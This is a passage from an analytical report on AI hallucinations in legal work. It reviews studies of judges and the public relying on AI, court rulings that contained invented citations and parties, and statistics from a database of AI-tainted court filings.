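But an appeal rate cannot show that the reasons were right, because losing parties appeal only if they suspect a mistake and can afford to pursue it. Suppose a debtor like Ms Reed paid £20 only after the six years had run out, and an AI-drafted ruling wrongly stated that the payment revived the debt. She would lose a case she should have won, without knowing she had grounds to appeal. Well-written reasons could make this more common by convincing more losing parties that the court was right. A small fall in appeals is therefore consistent with both better rulings and more persuasive mistakes. Decisions by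 Pakistan's High Courts to overturn these rulings would be better evidence, but they may take several years.

The researchers also used GPT to compare opinions that each judge had written before and after the training and submitted as part of their courses. The criteria were clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. GPT rated the later opinion higher about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers, who did not know which opinion was which, agreed with GPT's choice in 70.6% of comparisons, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%).

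But a lawyer who reads two opinions side by side can judge only what is on the page. An opinion can summarise a witness's evidence clearly but wrongly, or reason well from a case that held the opposite of what the opinion says. Finding such errors requires checking the case file and the cited authorities. The grades measure something close to the persuasiveness that Volokh's test rewards, so like that test they can miss these errors.

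In JudgeGPT's chat logs, nearly 60% of judges' prompts sought information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing or editing the text. In the remaining fifth, judges asked the chatbot to do the core of their job by asking it to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input. That share would come to roughly 40 requests for a judge with targeted training.

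Targeted training led judges to use AI more for summaries and for improving their own text, and less for open legal questions, which the course had described as especially prone to hallucination. That is encouraging, because a judge can check an edited paragraph against what they meant to write. The logs record logins and conversations, but not whether a judge opened a footnote or read the case behind it. When judges handed the reasoning to the AI, nobody knows how often the answer was wrong or how often the judge noticed.

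### From risk scores to written reasons

Some American judges have for years used a simpler kind of machine advice, a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on these scores and concluded that it does not suggest over-reliance.

The best evidence that Nielsen and colleagues summarise is a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges who saw a defendant's risk score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made about as many errors as judges who did not see it. The research they summarise also found that the influence of risk scores on sentencing in Virginia faded over time, and that judges there departed from the scores selectively, showing more leniency to young defendants and less to black defendants.

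These results are evidence against the fear that judges will do whatever a computer recommends, but weaker evidence that judges catch its mistakes. A judge who follows a recommendation 70% of the time may have reached the same view independently in most of those cases. By the team-error formula, the overall error rate could also have stayed the same if judges accepted some bad recommendations while good ones prevented an equal number of their own mistakes.

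The finding probably does not carry over to written reasons, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document generation out of their review. A judge given a risk score still has to do the reasoning, whereas an AI draft supplies it and may include an argument for the wrong result that the judge would not have thought of. The scores were also mediocre. In one set of studies, they ranked a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend or miss court above one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges may have ignored them because they were not worth following. Judges would trust a drafting tool more if it were nearly always right, and they would get less practice at finding its errors.

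Disagreeing with a draft also takes more work than disagreeing with a score, because a judge can reject a score by choosing a different bail condition but has to replace a rejected draft by writing another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI made fewer corrections. Labelling data is not legal work, and the participants had far less at stake than a judge has, but the same pressure to avoid extra effort surely exists in a court with thousands of cases waiting.

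A written explanation could also help readers catch errors, because it gives them more to check than a number does. A wrong date or an odd quotation can expose an error that a score would not reveal. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments outside law in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that helped people check the evidence made them less likely to. If that holds for judges, the effect of a draft depends largely on whether it directs them to the source or is merely persuasive. Accountability may help too, since the *International AI Safety Report* lists it among the factors that appear to change how strongly people defer to automated advice.

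### Legal advice for the public

People without legal training have fewer ways to notice a mistake. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) used three experiments with 288 people living in Britain to study how willing they are to act on AI advice. The researchers wrote 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property, modelled on real ones from an online forum. ChatGPT-4o answered all 18, and three UK-based lawyers each answered the questions in their own area of law. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers by ChatGPT and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each.

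| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers', and the second experiment found the same with new participants. The difference was small enough to be due to chance when the source was shown. Labelling the advice therefore mainly raised participants' confidence in the lawyers and did not lower their confidence in ChatGPT.

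In the third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell which answers came from a lawyer. For a random pair of answers, one from a lawyer and one from ChatGPT, participants would have rated the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So most people would often be unable to tell the difference, and those who could might not mind that an answer came from ChatGPT.

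The gap in willingness to act on the advice is modest, between a quarter and half a point on a nine-point scale, and no participant actually had to act on it. The lawyers were unpaid volunteers who wrote much shorter answers than they would give a client. Schneiders and colleagues can't say why people favoured ChatGPT. Its answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but scored as harder to read, and they suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

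The researchers did not assess whether the advice was correct, so the ratings cannot show that people trusted bad advice over good. But some of the published answers are worrying. One person's council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT cited planning statutes and advised complying with the council. The lawyer said that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that those rules do not restrict its colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice could have given up a fence they were free to build.

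Another question, about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", misnamed the statute. ChatGPT repeated the name and said the section bans obstructing the road. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984*, under which the offence is breaking a local traffic order. Each participant saw only one answer to each question, as most people using a chatbot do, so had nothing to compare it with.

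It can be reasonable to prefer AI advice. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* reports that the professors in the Stanford experiment also preferred AI answers, and that they marked their colleagues' answers as harmful 12.06% of the time, more than three times as often as the AI answers. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might well handle the fence correctly. If chatbots become more reliable than the short answers people could otherwise get, trusting them will usually be the better choice. The danger is that lay readers would also be confident acting on the chatbots' wrong answers, as the participants' ratings suggest.

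### Drafts with planted errors

The most direct test would be to give practising judges or lawyers AI drafts with planted errors and count how many they catch. A literature search found no such experiment, although one may exist. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about checking AI output and left practising advocates and judges to future research.

Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints for correctness. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the summary cut their review time from 148 seconds to 83 and increased their stated trust in the summaries. Without a count of the errors they missed, it is unclear whether they found errors faster or stopped looking sooner. Worledge and colleagues cite another small test, in which four software lawyers saved substantial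 time with an AI tool, but the researchers did not quantify the change in accuracy.

A good experiment would need a group of judges working without AI, so that researchers could separate over-reliance from mistakes the judges would have made anyway. Some of the AI drafts should be correct, so that researchers can count how often judges change a right answer to a wrong one. The faulty drafts should contain different kinds of error, because a judge who reliably spots an invented case may still miss a misstated holding or an omitted payment, and a single overall detection rate would hide that difference.

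The hardest choice is how many drafts should contain an error. If 100 judges each read ten drafts and one draft in twenty was faulty, they would see only 50 errors in total. If they caught 30, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. If half the drafts were faulty, the margin would shrink to about four points, but the judges would soon expect mistakes and read more carefully than they do at work. In the Indian survey, students who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often, which suggests that experience of errors changes behaviour. Researchers could avoid alerting the judges by planting rare errors in a court's ordinary work over many months, but someone would have to remove every error a judge missed before the ruling took effect.

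## Court rulings that contained AI errors

Several courts have issued rulings that contained AI errors. The case records often show who wrote the faulty text, who should have checked it and who eventually noticed the errors. The fullest record comes from Mississippi.

### The Mississippi restraining order

In 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students, parents and organisations challenged it in June in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. They asked Henry Wingate, a federal district judge, for a temporary restraining order, which would briefly suspend the law while the court considered whether to block it for longer. He granted the order on 20 July.

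*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants who had not been sued. The order also stated that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law, although the record contained no evidence of this. It relied on declarations (formal written statements of evidence) from four people who do not appear in the record.

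The order also quoted four phrases that the law does not contain: "race or sex stereotyping", "race or sex scapegoating", "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". President Trump's 2020 executive order on diversity training defines the first two. A model asked about a law of this kind could easily produce the vocabulary such laws usually use, though nobody has established that this happened.

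The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later, in a motion that the plaintiffs did not oppose. The court granted the motion the next day, as Grassley (2025), chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, noted in a letter to the judge. The court then removed the order from the public docket and posted a corrected version. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the new version was backdated to 20 July and came without an explanation.

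The state asked the court to put the original order back on the docket, marked as superseded. Wingate refused on 1 August and called the errors "clerical". *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI* (Smith, 2025) reports that he also ruled that the court had no obligation to explain them. The public could still read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

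Grassley asked whether the judge's chambers had used AI. In October, Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the docket. He said someone had mistakenly posted an early draft before it went through the chambers' usual several levels of review, which include software that checks citations. He said he had removed the draft from public view to prevent anyone, particularly litigants without lawyers, from citing it in later cases.

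Wingate also explained that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the core legal reasoning. That distinction is hard to accept for this order, because a court deciding whether to suspend a law needs to know what the law prohibits and what harm it is causing. The invented quotations concerned what the law prohibits, and the three universities' supposed cancellations concerned the harm.

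The corrected version still cited an invented case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, as a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Robinson notes that the news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation in July 2025. Wingate's letter, written three months later, doesn't mention it.

His account of a draft that skipped review does not easily explain *Cousins*, and both possible explanations are more worrying than one misfiled draft. If the corrected order went through normal review, several readers and a citation checker missed an invented case. If it did not, the chambers skipped review twice in four days, the second time while correcting errors that the first lapse had caused.

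Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff now print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing would have exposed *Cousins*, because staff would have found no such case, but a reader can find the invented plaintiffs and witnesses only by opening the case file.

### What the appeals court attributed to AI

In August 2025 Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends. The *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) blocked selected sections of the law statewide. On 22 October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

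The invented material that the court criticised was in the two versions of the July restraining order, not in the later injunction that the court overturned. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) also distinguishes the two, noting that the restraining order came first. The case is therefore not an example of an appeals court striking down an injunction written by AI.

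Judge Jerry Smith's opinion criticises three things, and they have different connections to AI:

| What the opinion criticises | Connection to AI |
|---|---|
| Invented parties, facts, quotations and witnesses in the first order | Wingate says that a clerk used Perplexity on the draft, and the opinion relies on his account |
| The non-existent *Cousins* case in the corrected order | Probably AI, but his letter does not explain it |
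| Misreadings of Supreme Court precedent | Ordinary legal error, with no finding that AI caused it |

One remark in the opinion blurs the last of these distinctions. Arrington reports that the reviewing court accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of disregarding and twisting the law, seemingly to advance a policy agenda. The remark is a rebuke to the judge, and no evidence about Perplexity supports it. The reviewing court also spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the law, which would hardly have been necessary if the chatbot's fabrications had been the only problem. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

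Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges asked at the hearing whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. Nobody could have answered with much confidence, since Wingate could not forget what he had read and decide again. Giving the case to a new judge avoids the question, because nobody then has to prove what influenced Wingate.

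The Fifth Circuit rarely reassigns a case to another judge. It uses two tests, broadly whether the judge could set aside earlier views and whether an outside observer might doubt the judge's impartiality, and it found that reassignment was justified under both. Two of the three judges on the panel supported the harsh description of Wingate's work. The third, Judge Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and ordered the reassignment.

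The court sanctioned no one. The plaintiffs, who had neither drafted the orders nor opposed the correction, bore the practical loss. Their lawyer told the Associated Press that the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court refused one. The plaintiffs might have lost the injunction anyway because of the legal errors, and the opinion does not show how much the invented material contributed.

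### An intern's research in New Jersey

Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion the same week that Wingate replaced his order. In *In re CorMedix Securities Litigation*, investors accused a drug company of misleading them, and on 30 June 2025 Neals refused to dismiss their claim. The company's lawyers wrote to him on 22 July, listing quotations that did not appear in the decisions he had cited and three decisions whose outcomes he had misstated. He withdrew the opinion the next day.

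In a letter that October, Neals wrote that a law student interning in his chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and against chambers policy. As in Mississippi, the draft was released before the usual review.

The New Jersey errors were harder to see than most of those in Mississippi. The cited cases existed, so a reader had to open each decision to learn that the quotation was missing or that the other side had won. The company's lawyers had the skill to do this and, having just lost, a strong reason to. Even so, the opinion stood for three weeks. By the time the company's lawyers wrote, investors' lawyers in a separate lawsuit had cited it to support their own claim.

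The R Street Institute, an American think tank, attributes both judges' mistakes to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, but this doesn't quite fit the judges' accounts. Automation bias requires someone to consider a machine's output and trust it too readily. The clerk and the intern may have done that, but the judges say the drafts never reached the people who were supposed to check them. If so, more careful reviewers would not have helped, but requiring the judge's recorded approval before anyone could post an order might have. The judges' accounts are the only evidence of what happened inside the two chambers, and a judge has an obvious interest in saying that a bad draft was issued before it was reviewed.

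### A party's draft order in Georgia

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the case merely by publishing a notice. The court refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently written the order. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, then sign it if they agree.

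The wife appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. According to the Court of Appeals of Georgia, the husband's lawyer responded with a brief containing 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant. He cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. In June 2025 the appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed. The court suspected from the pattern of errors that he had used generative AI, but he had not admitted it.

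Errors that enter a ruling this way may be the hardest for a court to prevent, because a ban on AI in the judge's chambers would not affect them. The judge signs a text written by someone who wants a particular result and may have used any tool. The judge has also already decided who should win, which is a reason to read the text quickly. Ms Reed, the debtor in the invented example, could face the same problem if a lender's lawyers drafted the order against her. She would have the right to object but would probably not know how to look up the cases it cites.

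### Rulings in Argentina, India and Brazil

In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of robbery. The case became public because the written judgment included a line, evidently from a chatbot to its user, saying that point four had been re-edited without citations and was ready to copy and paste. The appeals chamber annulled the conviction in October and ordered a new trial before another judge.

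The chamber objected that the judge appeared to have handed part of the reasoning to a chatbot, and nobody could tell how much. A convicted person is entitled to the judge's own reasons, so the ruling could be defective even if it contained no false citations or other errors. If the judge had deleted one line, there would probably have been no sign that a chatbot was involved.

Indian courts have disagreed about what should happen when a ruling relies on false citations but may reach the right result. In August 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada rejected objections to a surveyor's report in a property dispute, citing four judgments that did not exist. The defendants challenged the ruling in the High Court of Andhra Pradesh. The judge told the High Court that she was using an AI tool for the first time and had believed the citations were genuine. The High Court warned against such use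 but let the ruling stand because it considered the legal principles correct despite the invented cases.

The defendants then went to India's Supreme Court, which took a much stricter view in February 2026. It said that a decision based on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely an error, and temporarily barred the trial court from relying on the surveyor's report.

The High Court's approach has some merit. If the law plainly supports a result, the winning side should not have to argue the case again because the judge cited the wrong source. But an appeal court that would have reached the same result cannot say that the trial judge would have done so without four apparently decisive precedents, a difficulty the Fifth Circuit judge raised. The approach also works badly in close cases, where an invented precedent is most likely to have changed the result.

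The Brazilian case is the earliest. In 2023 the National Council of Justice, which supervises Brazil's judges, opened an investigation into a federal judge in the state of Acre. He had signed a decision that attributed invented rulings to the Superior Court of Justice. An assistant had prepared the text with ChatGPT, and the losing side's lawyer discovered the error. The judge called the error a mere mistake and blamed his workload.

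### Who noticed the errors

| Ruling | Source of the error | Who noticed | What happened to the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fitch*, first order | Law clerk | Losing party, after two days | Court replaced it |
| *Fitch*, corrected order | Unexplained | News site, within days | Appeals court criticised it 15 months later |
| *CorMedix* | Intern | Losing party, after three weeks | Judge withdrew it |
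| *Shahid* | Opposing lawyer's draft | Losing party, on appeal | Appeals court cancelled it |
| Esquel | Judge or staff | Appeals chamber | Chamber annulled it |
| Vijayawada | Judge | Losing party, on appeal | High Court upheld it; Supreme Court intervened |
| Acre | Assistant | Losing party's lawyer | Supervisory body investigated the judge |

The losing party found the errors in five of the seven cases, which fits the earlier argument that an opponent is a better check than a neutral reader. The check also depends heavily on who lost. The losers in *Fitch* and *CorMedix*, a state government and a company with a large law firm, only had to write to the judge, while the wife in Georgia had to appeal.

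*Cousins* shows a gap in this protection. The state's lawyers had already complained about the first order when the corrected one appeared, and they were clearly reading closely. Yet journalists were the first to question the case publicly. After an embarrassing correction, readers may reasonably assume that someone has checked everything.

The table can't show how often a second clerk or citation checker stops an AI error, because a draft that fails such a check never becomes a ruling. These cases therefore don't show that internal review doesn't work, and in the two American federal cases, the judges say nobody carried it out.

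### Judges who disclosed their use

Some judges have disclosed in a ruling that they used AI. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, did so in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). A landscaper had installed an in-ground trampoline, a child was injured on it, and the landscaper's insurer refused to defend him in the resulting lawsuit. The dispute was partly about whether the installation counted as landscaping. Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and the answer from both was that it could. His questions about "landscaping" led Purushothama and colleagues to test how models respond to rewording.

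The court ruled for the insurer because the landscaper had said in his application that he did no work on recreational equipment, so the chatbots' answers did not decide the case. Newsom wrote separately to suggest that judges might consult chatbots as well as dictionaries about the ordinary meaning of words. He discussed the risk of hallucination and printed his questions and the answers in an appendix, so any reader could repeat the questions or object to their wording.

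Publishing the exchange opened the method to criticism, and Newsom later improved it. In *United States v. Deleon*, decided a few months afterwards, he asked three chatbots a question about the phrase "physically restrained" ten times each and reported how the answers varied. Repeating the question addresses variation between runs, but not the effect of wording that Purushothama and colleagues found.

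In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed a more routine use of AI. He had to decide whether the tax authority should hand over certain documents, and he summarised the papers with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary supplies to judges. He wrote that he had treated the summaries as a first draft, checked that they were accurate and done no legal research with AI. He said the case suited this method because it was a limited procedural question, both sides had put their whole argument in writing, and he did not have to decide whether any witness was honest.

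Those conditions also make errors easier to catch. The parties had written the submissions that Copilot summarised, so each could see whether the ruling misdescribed its argument. But the judge still has to notice anything the summary left out, and no outsider has compared McNall's summaries with the full papers.

Judges have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In a 2026 appellate opinion quoted by Legal Tech Monitor, Judge Edith Jones wrote that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". A judge can avoid that perception by not using AI or by using it without saying so. Newsom and McNall were also confident enough in their methods to publish them, so their rulings are a poor guide to undisclosed AI use by judges.

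### What reported cases leave out

Reported cases show how an error can get through a court, but not how often this happens, because the share of errors that people find is unknown. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country's judges issue 100,000 rulings with AI help in a year and ten scandals follow. One ruling in 10,000 could have contained a serious error, with every error found, or one in 100 could have, with only 1% found.

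The publicly known errors are also a biased sample of the kinds of error. For example, 100 rulings might cite an invented case and another 100 might omit a fact that would have changed the result. If losing parties discover half of the invented cases but only one in 20 of the omissions, the public will hear about 50 invented cases and five omissions. Invented cases would then seem ten times as common as omissions, although the two were equally frequent.

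AI has probably caused errors of reasoning in court rulings that no one has traced to it. Nearly all the reported errors are invented sources or false quotations, which anyone can prove by looking for the source. A model's wrong inference looks like a judge's, so an appeals court will correct it as an ordinary legal error and has no reason to ask whether AI was used. If AI had contributed to the misreadings of precedent in Wingate's injunction, the published opinion would look much the same.

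The sample also leaves out most of the people with the least protection. In the Los Angeles debt cases that Worledge and colleagues studied, few defendants responded. If a court used AI to check the undefended claims, the debtor would not be there to find a mistake made against them, and the mistake would be unlikely to appear in any case report.

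## Court records and surveys on AI use and error

Most of the AI errors in court records come from the parties and their lawyers, not from judges. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects decisions about such errors in a public database, AI Hallucination Cases. He started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. By late November the total was 2,334.

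### How a case gets into the database

Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal. Charlotin includes a decision if it discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, though he makes some exceptions. He leaves out false citations that have no apparent connection with AI.

An error therefore enters the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds the decision. If a lawyer withdraws a false citation after a call from the other side, there may be no decision to find. The database would also have no entry for Ms Reed, the invented debtor, if a chatbot wrongly persuaded her to give up a good defence.

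The entries don't correspond exactly to filings either. The January 2026 list appears to include one Maryland dispute twice, under two spellings of the defendant's name.

About two-thirds of the entries are American, but Charlotin told Robert that American court information is easier to obtain, so this doesn't show that Americans make most of the errors. Some researchers keep national lists with their own counting rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Lee's total rose from 76 in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) to 100 eight weeks later, in late October. In Canada, Macintosh Zheng (2026) counted 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026.

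### Who made the errors, and what kind

Vaquill downloaded Charlotin's data in October 2026 and found that 885 of the American entries (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the rest concerned experts, prosecutors or judges. According to Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the same database had 160 American cases with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers a year earlier. The total has grown about fivefold since then, but the self-represented share has stayed close to 60%.

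Charlotin also records what was wrong with each filing. The table compares two saved copies of his list, from January and May 2026, each showing the 50 most recent decisions. A decision can fall into more than one of the lower rows.

| | 13–26 January | 19–29 May |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented litigant | 30 | 30 |
| Lawyer | 18 | 20 |
| Invented source or document | 47 | 42 |
| False quotation | 11 | 14 |
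| Misrepresented source | 16 | 28 |

Fabricated authority was still the most common fault in May, but misstated authority had become much more common. A rise as large as the one from 16 to 28 would occur by chance only about 2% or 3% of the time. Charlotin may have started classifying decisions more thoroughly, which could explain the change. But a federal appeals court had noticed the same shift by February. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote that hallucinations now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases.

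Of the 100 decisions, 44 involved a misrepresented source. In 41 of those, the filing also contained an invented source, and in only one was misrepresentation the sole problem. Still, filings that only misrepresent sources should be fairly common, because retrieval-based tools tend to cite real documents and sometimes misstate them.

The most likely explanation for the overlap between invented cases and misstatements is that courts find misstatements mainly after an invented case has made them suspicious. Some of the overlap may also arise because careless filers tend to make both kinds of error. But if courts rely on invented cases as a warning, they will catch fewer misstatements as models invent fewer cases.

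### Whether the number is still rising

The database grew very quickly at first. In December 2025 eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) noted that the total had risen from 149 to 690 in about six months. Later totals show how many entries Charlotin added per day between one count and the next:

| Date | Total cases | Added per day since previous count |
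|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| Late January 2026 | 979 | 7.0 |
| End of May 2026 | 1,522 | 4.4 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 4.9 |
| Late November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

These figures partly reflect how quickly Charlotin adds decisions, because he can add old ones at any time. Counting decisions by their date is better. In Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, published around May 2026, he said growth had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter.

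Robert reports later counts of 462 decisions for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with only 117 listed for the fourth by 23 November. The counts fall each quarter, but those for the most recent quarters are probably incomplete. The first two are now above the plateau that Charlotin described in the spring, presumably because he has found more decisions since. If the third quarter's count grew by 15%, the increase from 400 to 462, it would reach about 432, almost level with the second quarter.

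Another count points to late additions. In October, Demir found 1,264 decisions from 2026 in the database. The quarterly counts in November total 1,390, or 126 more. Even if every fourth-quarter decision was new, at least nine of the additions were decisions from earlier in the year.

At its current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 decisions, little more than half the third quarter's number, and late additions would have to be unusually large to close that gap. The number of decisions has therefore stopped growing and may well be falling, but it is too early to say by how much.

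### More use, more error or more detection

A rising count does not mean that AI tools are making more mistakes. The number of decisions depends on how many documents people file (*F*), the share they write with AI (*u*), the share of those that still contain a hallucination when filed (*h*), and the share of those that lead to a decision someone records (*d*):

recorded decisions = *F* × *u* × *h* × *d*

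Suppose that people file 100,000 documents a year and write 20% of them with AI. If 2% of the AI-assisted documents contain a hallucination and 10% of those lead to a recorded decision, the database gains 40 entries. The next year, AI use doubles to 40%, the error rate falls to 1.5% and detection doubles to 20%. The database now gains 120 entries, three times as many, although each AI-assisted document is safer than before. (All these rates are invented.)

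There is good evidence that AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Summer associates are law students working at firms for a few months, so the survey is weak evidence about older lawyers or people without lawyers, though use has probably risen among those groups too.

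Changes in detection are harder to measure. eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the growth in 2025, because it should also have uncovered many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is some evidence that Charlotin didn't simply get better at searching, since he can search old decisions as easily as new ones. But it doesn't rule out that judges and opposing lawyers became more alert. If nobody noticed an invented case in 2023, no judge wrote about it, so later searches of court decisions won't find it.

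The count also depends on a few contributors. Charlotin credits one of them, Jesse Schaefer, with 12 of the 50 decisions in the May list. If someone like him stopped looking, the count could fall even if nothing had changed in the courts.

Charlotin attributes the recent decline mostly to better AI models and tools, which would mean that *h* has fallen. That is plausible, but Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in models up to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and did not test later ones. People may also check more carefully before they file. Alternatively, judges may have grown tired of writing about false citations, or the errors may have shifted towards misstatements that fewer people notice. Either would reduce *d*, and the second would lower the count without reducing the harm.

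Checking a random sample of filings would distinguish between these explanations, because it would measure the error rate without waiting for someone to complain. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered". Given how many documents courts receive, that is fair for the errors they have found, but his database can't show how many errors they have missed.

### Which lawyers get caught

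Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, used Charlotin's data to find out which American lawyers the courts had caught. She took 114 cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025, read the court orders and looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved more than one firm, so her sample contains 129 firms and government offices.

Of these, 50.4% were lawyers practising alone and 39.5% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies that did not fit either label.

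Small firms may be more prone to these errors. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, and a lawyer who works alone has no colleague to check a draft. But she did not compare her sample with small firms' share of all court filings. If small firms filed 90% of the documents in the kinds of dispute she studied, her result would be expected even if small and large firms were equally careful. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, so their lawyers could be using AI just as carelessly.

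The data contain even less information about which tools are to blame. Only 34 of the 114 cases included a named tool. Of these, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's tools and three involved those of LexisNexis. Vaquill's larger count includes a named tool in only 117 of 587 entries for American lawyers. ChatGPT is the most common tool in both counts, but it may also be the tool that lawyers use most. It is also unknown whether lawyers admit to using ChatGPT more or less readily than other tools.

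### A specialist tool in *United States v. Farris*

Lawyers sometimes assume they can safely rely on a legal publisher's tool. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), defense lawyer Steven Howe used Westlaw's CoCounsel to write two briefs in a criminal appeal. His client, John Farris, was challenging a longer sentence he had received for leading others in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents, CoCounsel produced a first draft, and Howe then worked on it for six hours.

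The judges first became suspicious because the file containing the main brief was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they read the briefs, they found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The briefs also misdescribed two real cases. Howe claimed that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a sentence increase of the kind Farris was challenging, but it had upheld one. The court in *United States v. Anthony* did overturn an increase, but the issue was how to count the participants in a crime, which was irrelevant to Farris. The defendant in *Anthony* had even conceded that he directed others.

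Every case Howe cited exists, so a search for the case names would have found nothing wrong. Only someone who read *Washington* would have learned that it supported the other side. Howe had practised for 40 years without being disciplined and said he was unfamiliar with the program.

The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It also appointed a new lawyer to write new briefs, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence. Farris had not chosen Howe. A court had appointed Howe because Farris could not afford a lawyer.

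### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

In another criminal appeal, the errors concerned the facts. Oscar Renee Sandoval, sentenced to life for murdering the mother of his children, was appealing against his conviction. His lawyer, Stephen Aarons, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the resulting brief contained false testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The brief apparently included invented statements that the gunman wore dark trousers and a white shirt.

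The New Mexico Supreme Court fined Aarons $5,000 in September 2026, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. Aarons said he had made an honest mistake and had not understood how far AI could invent facts.

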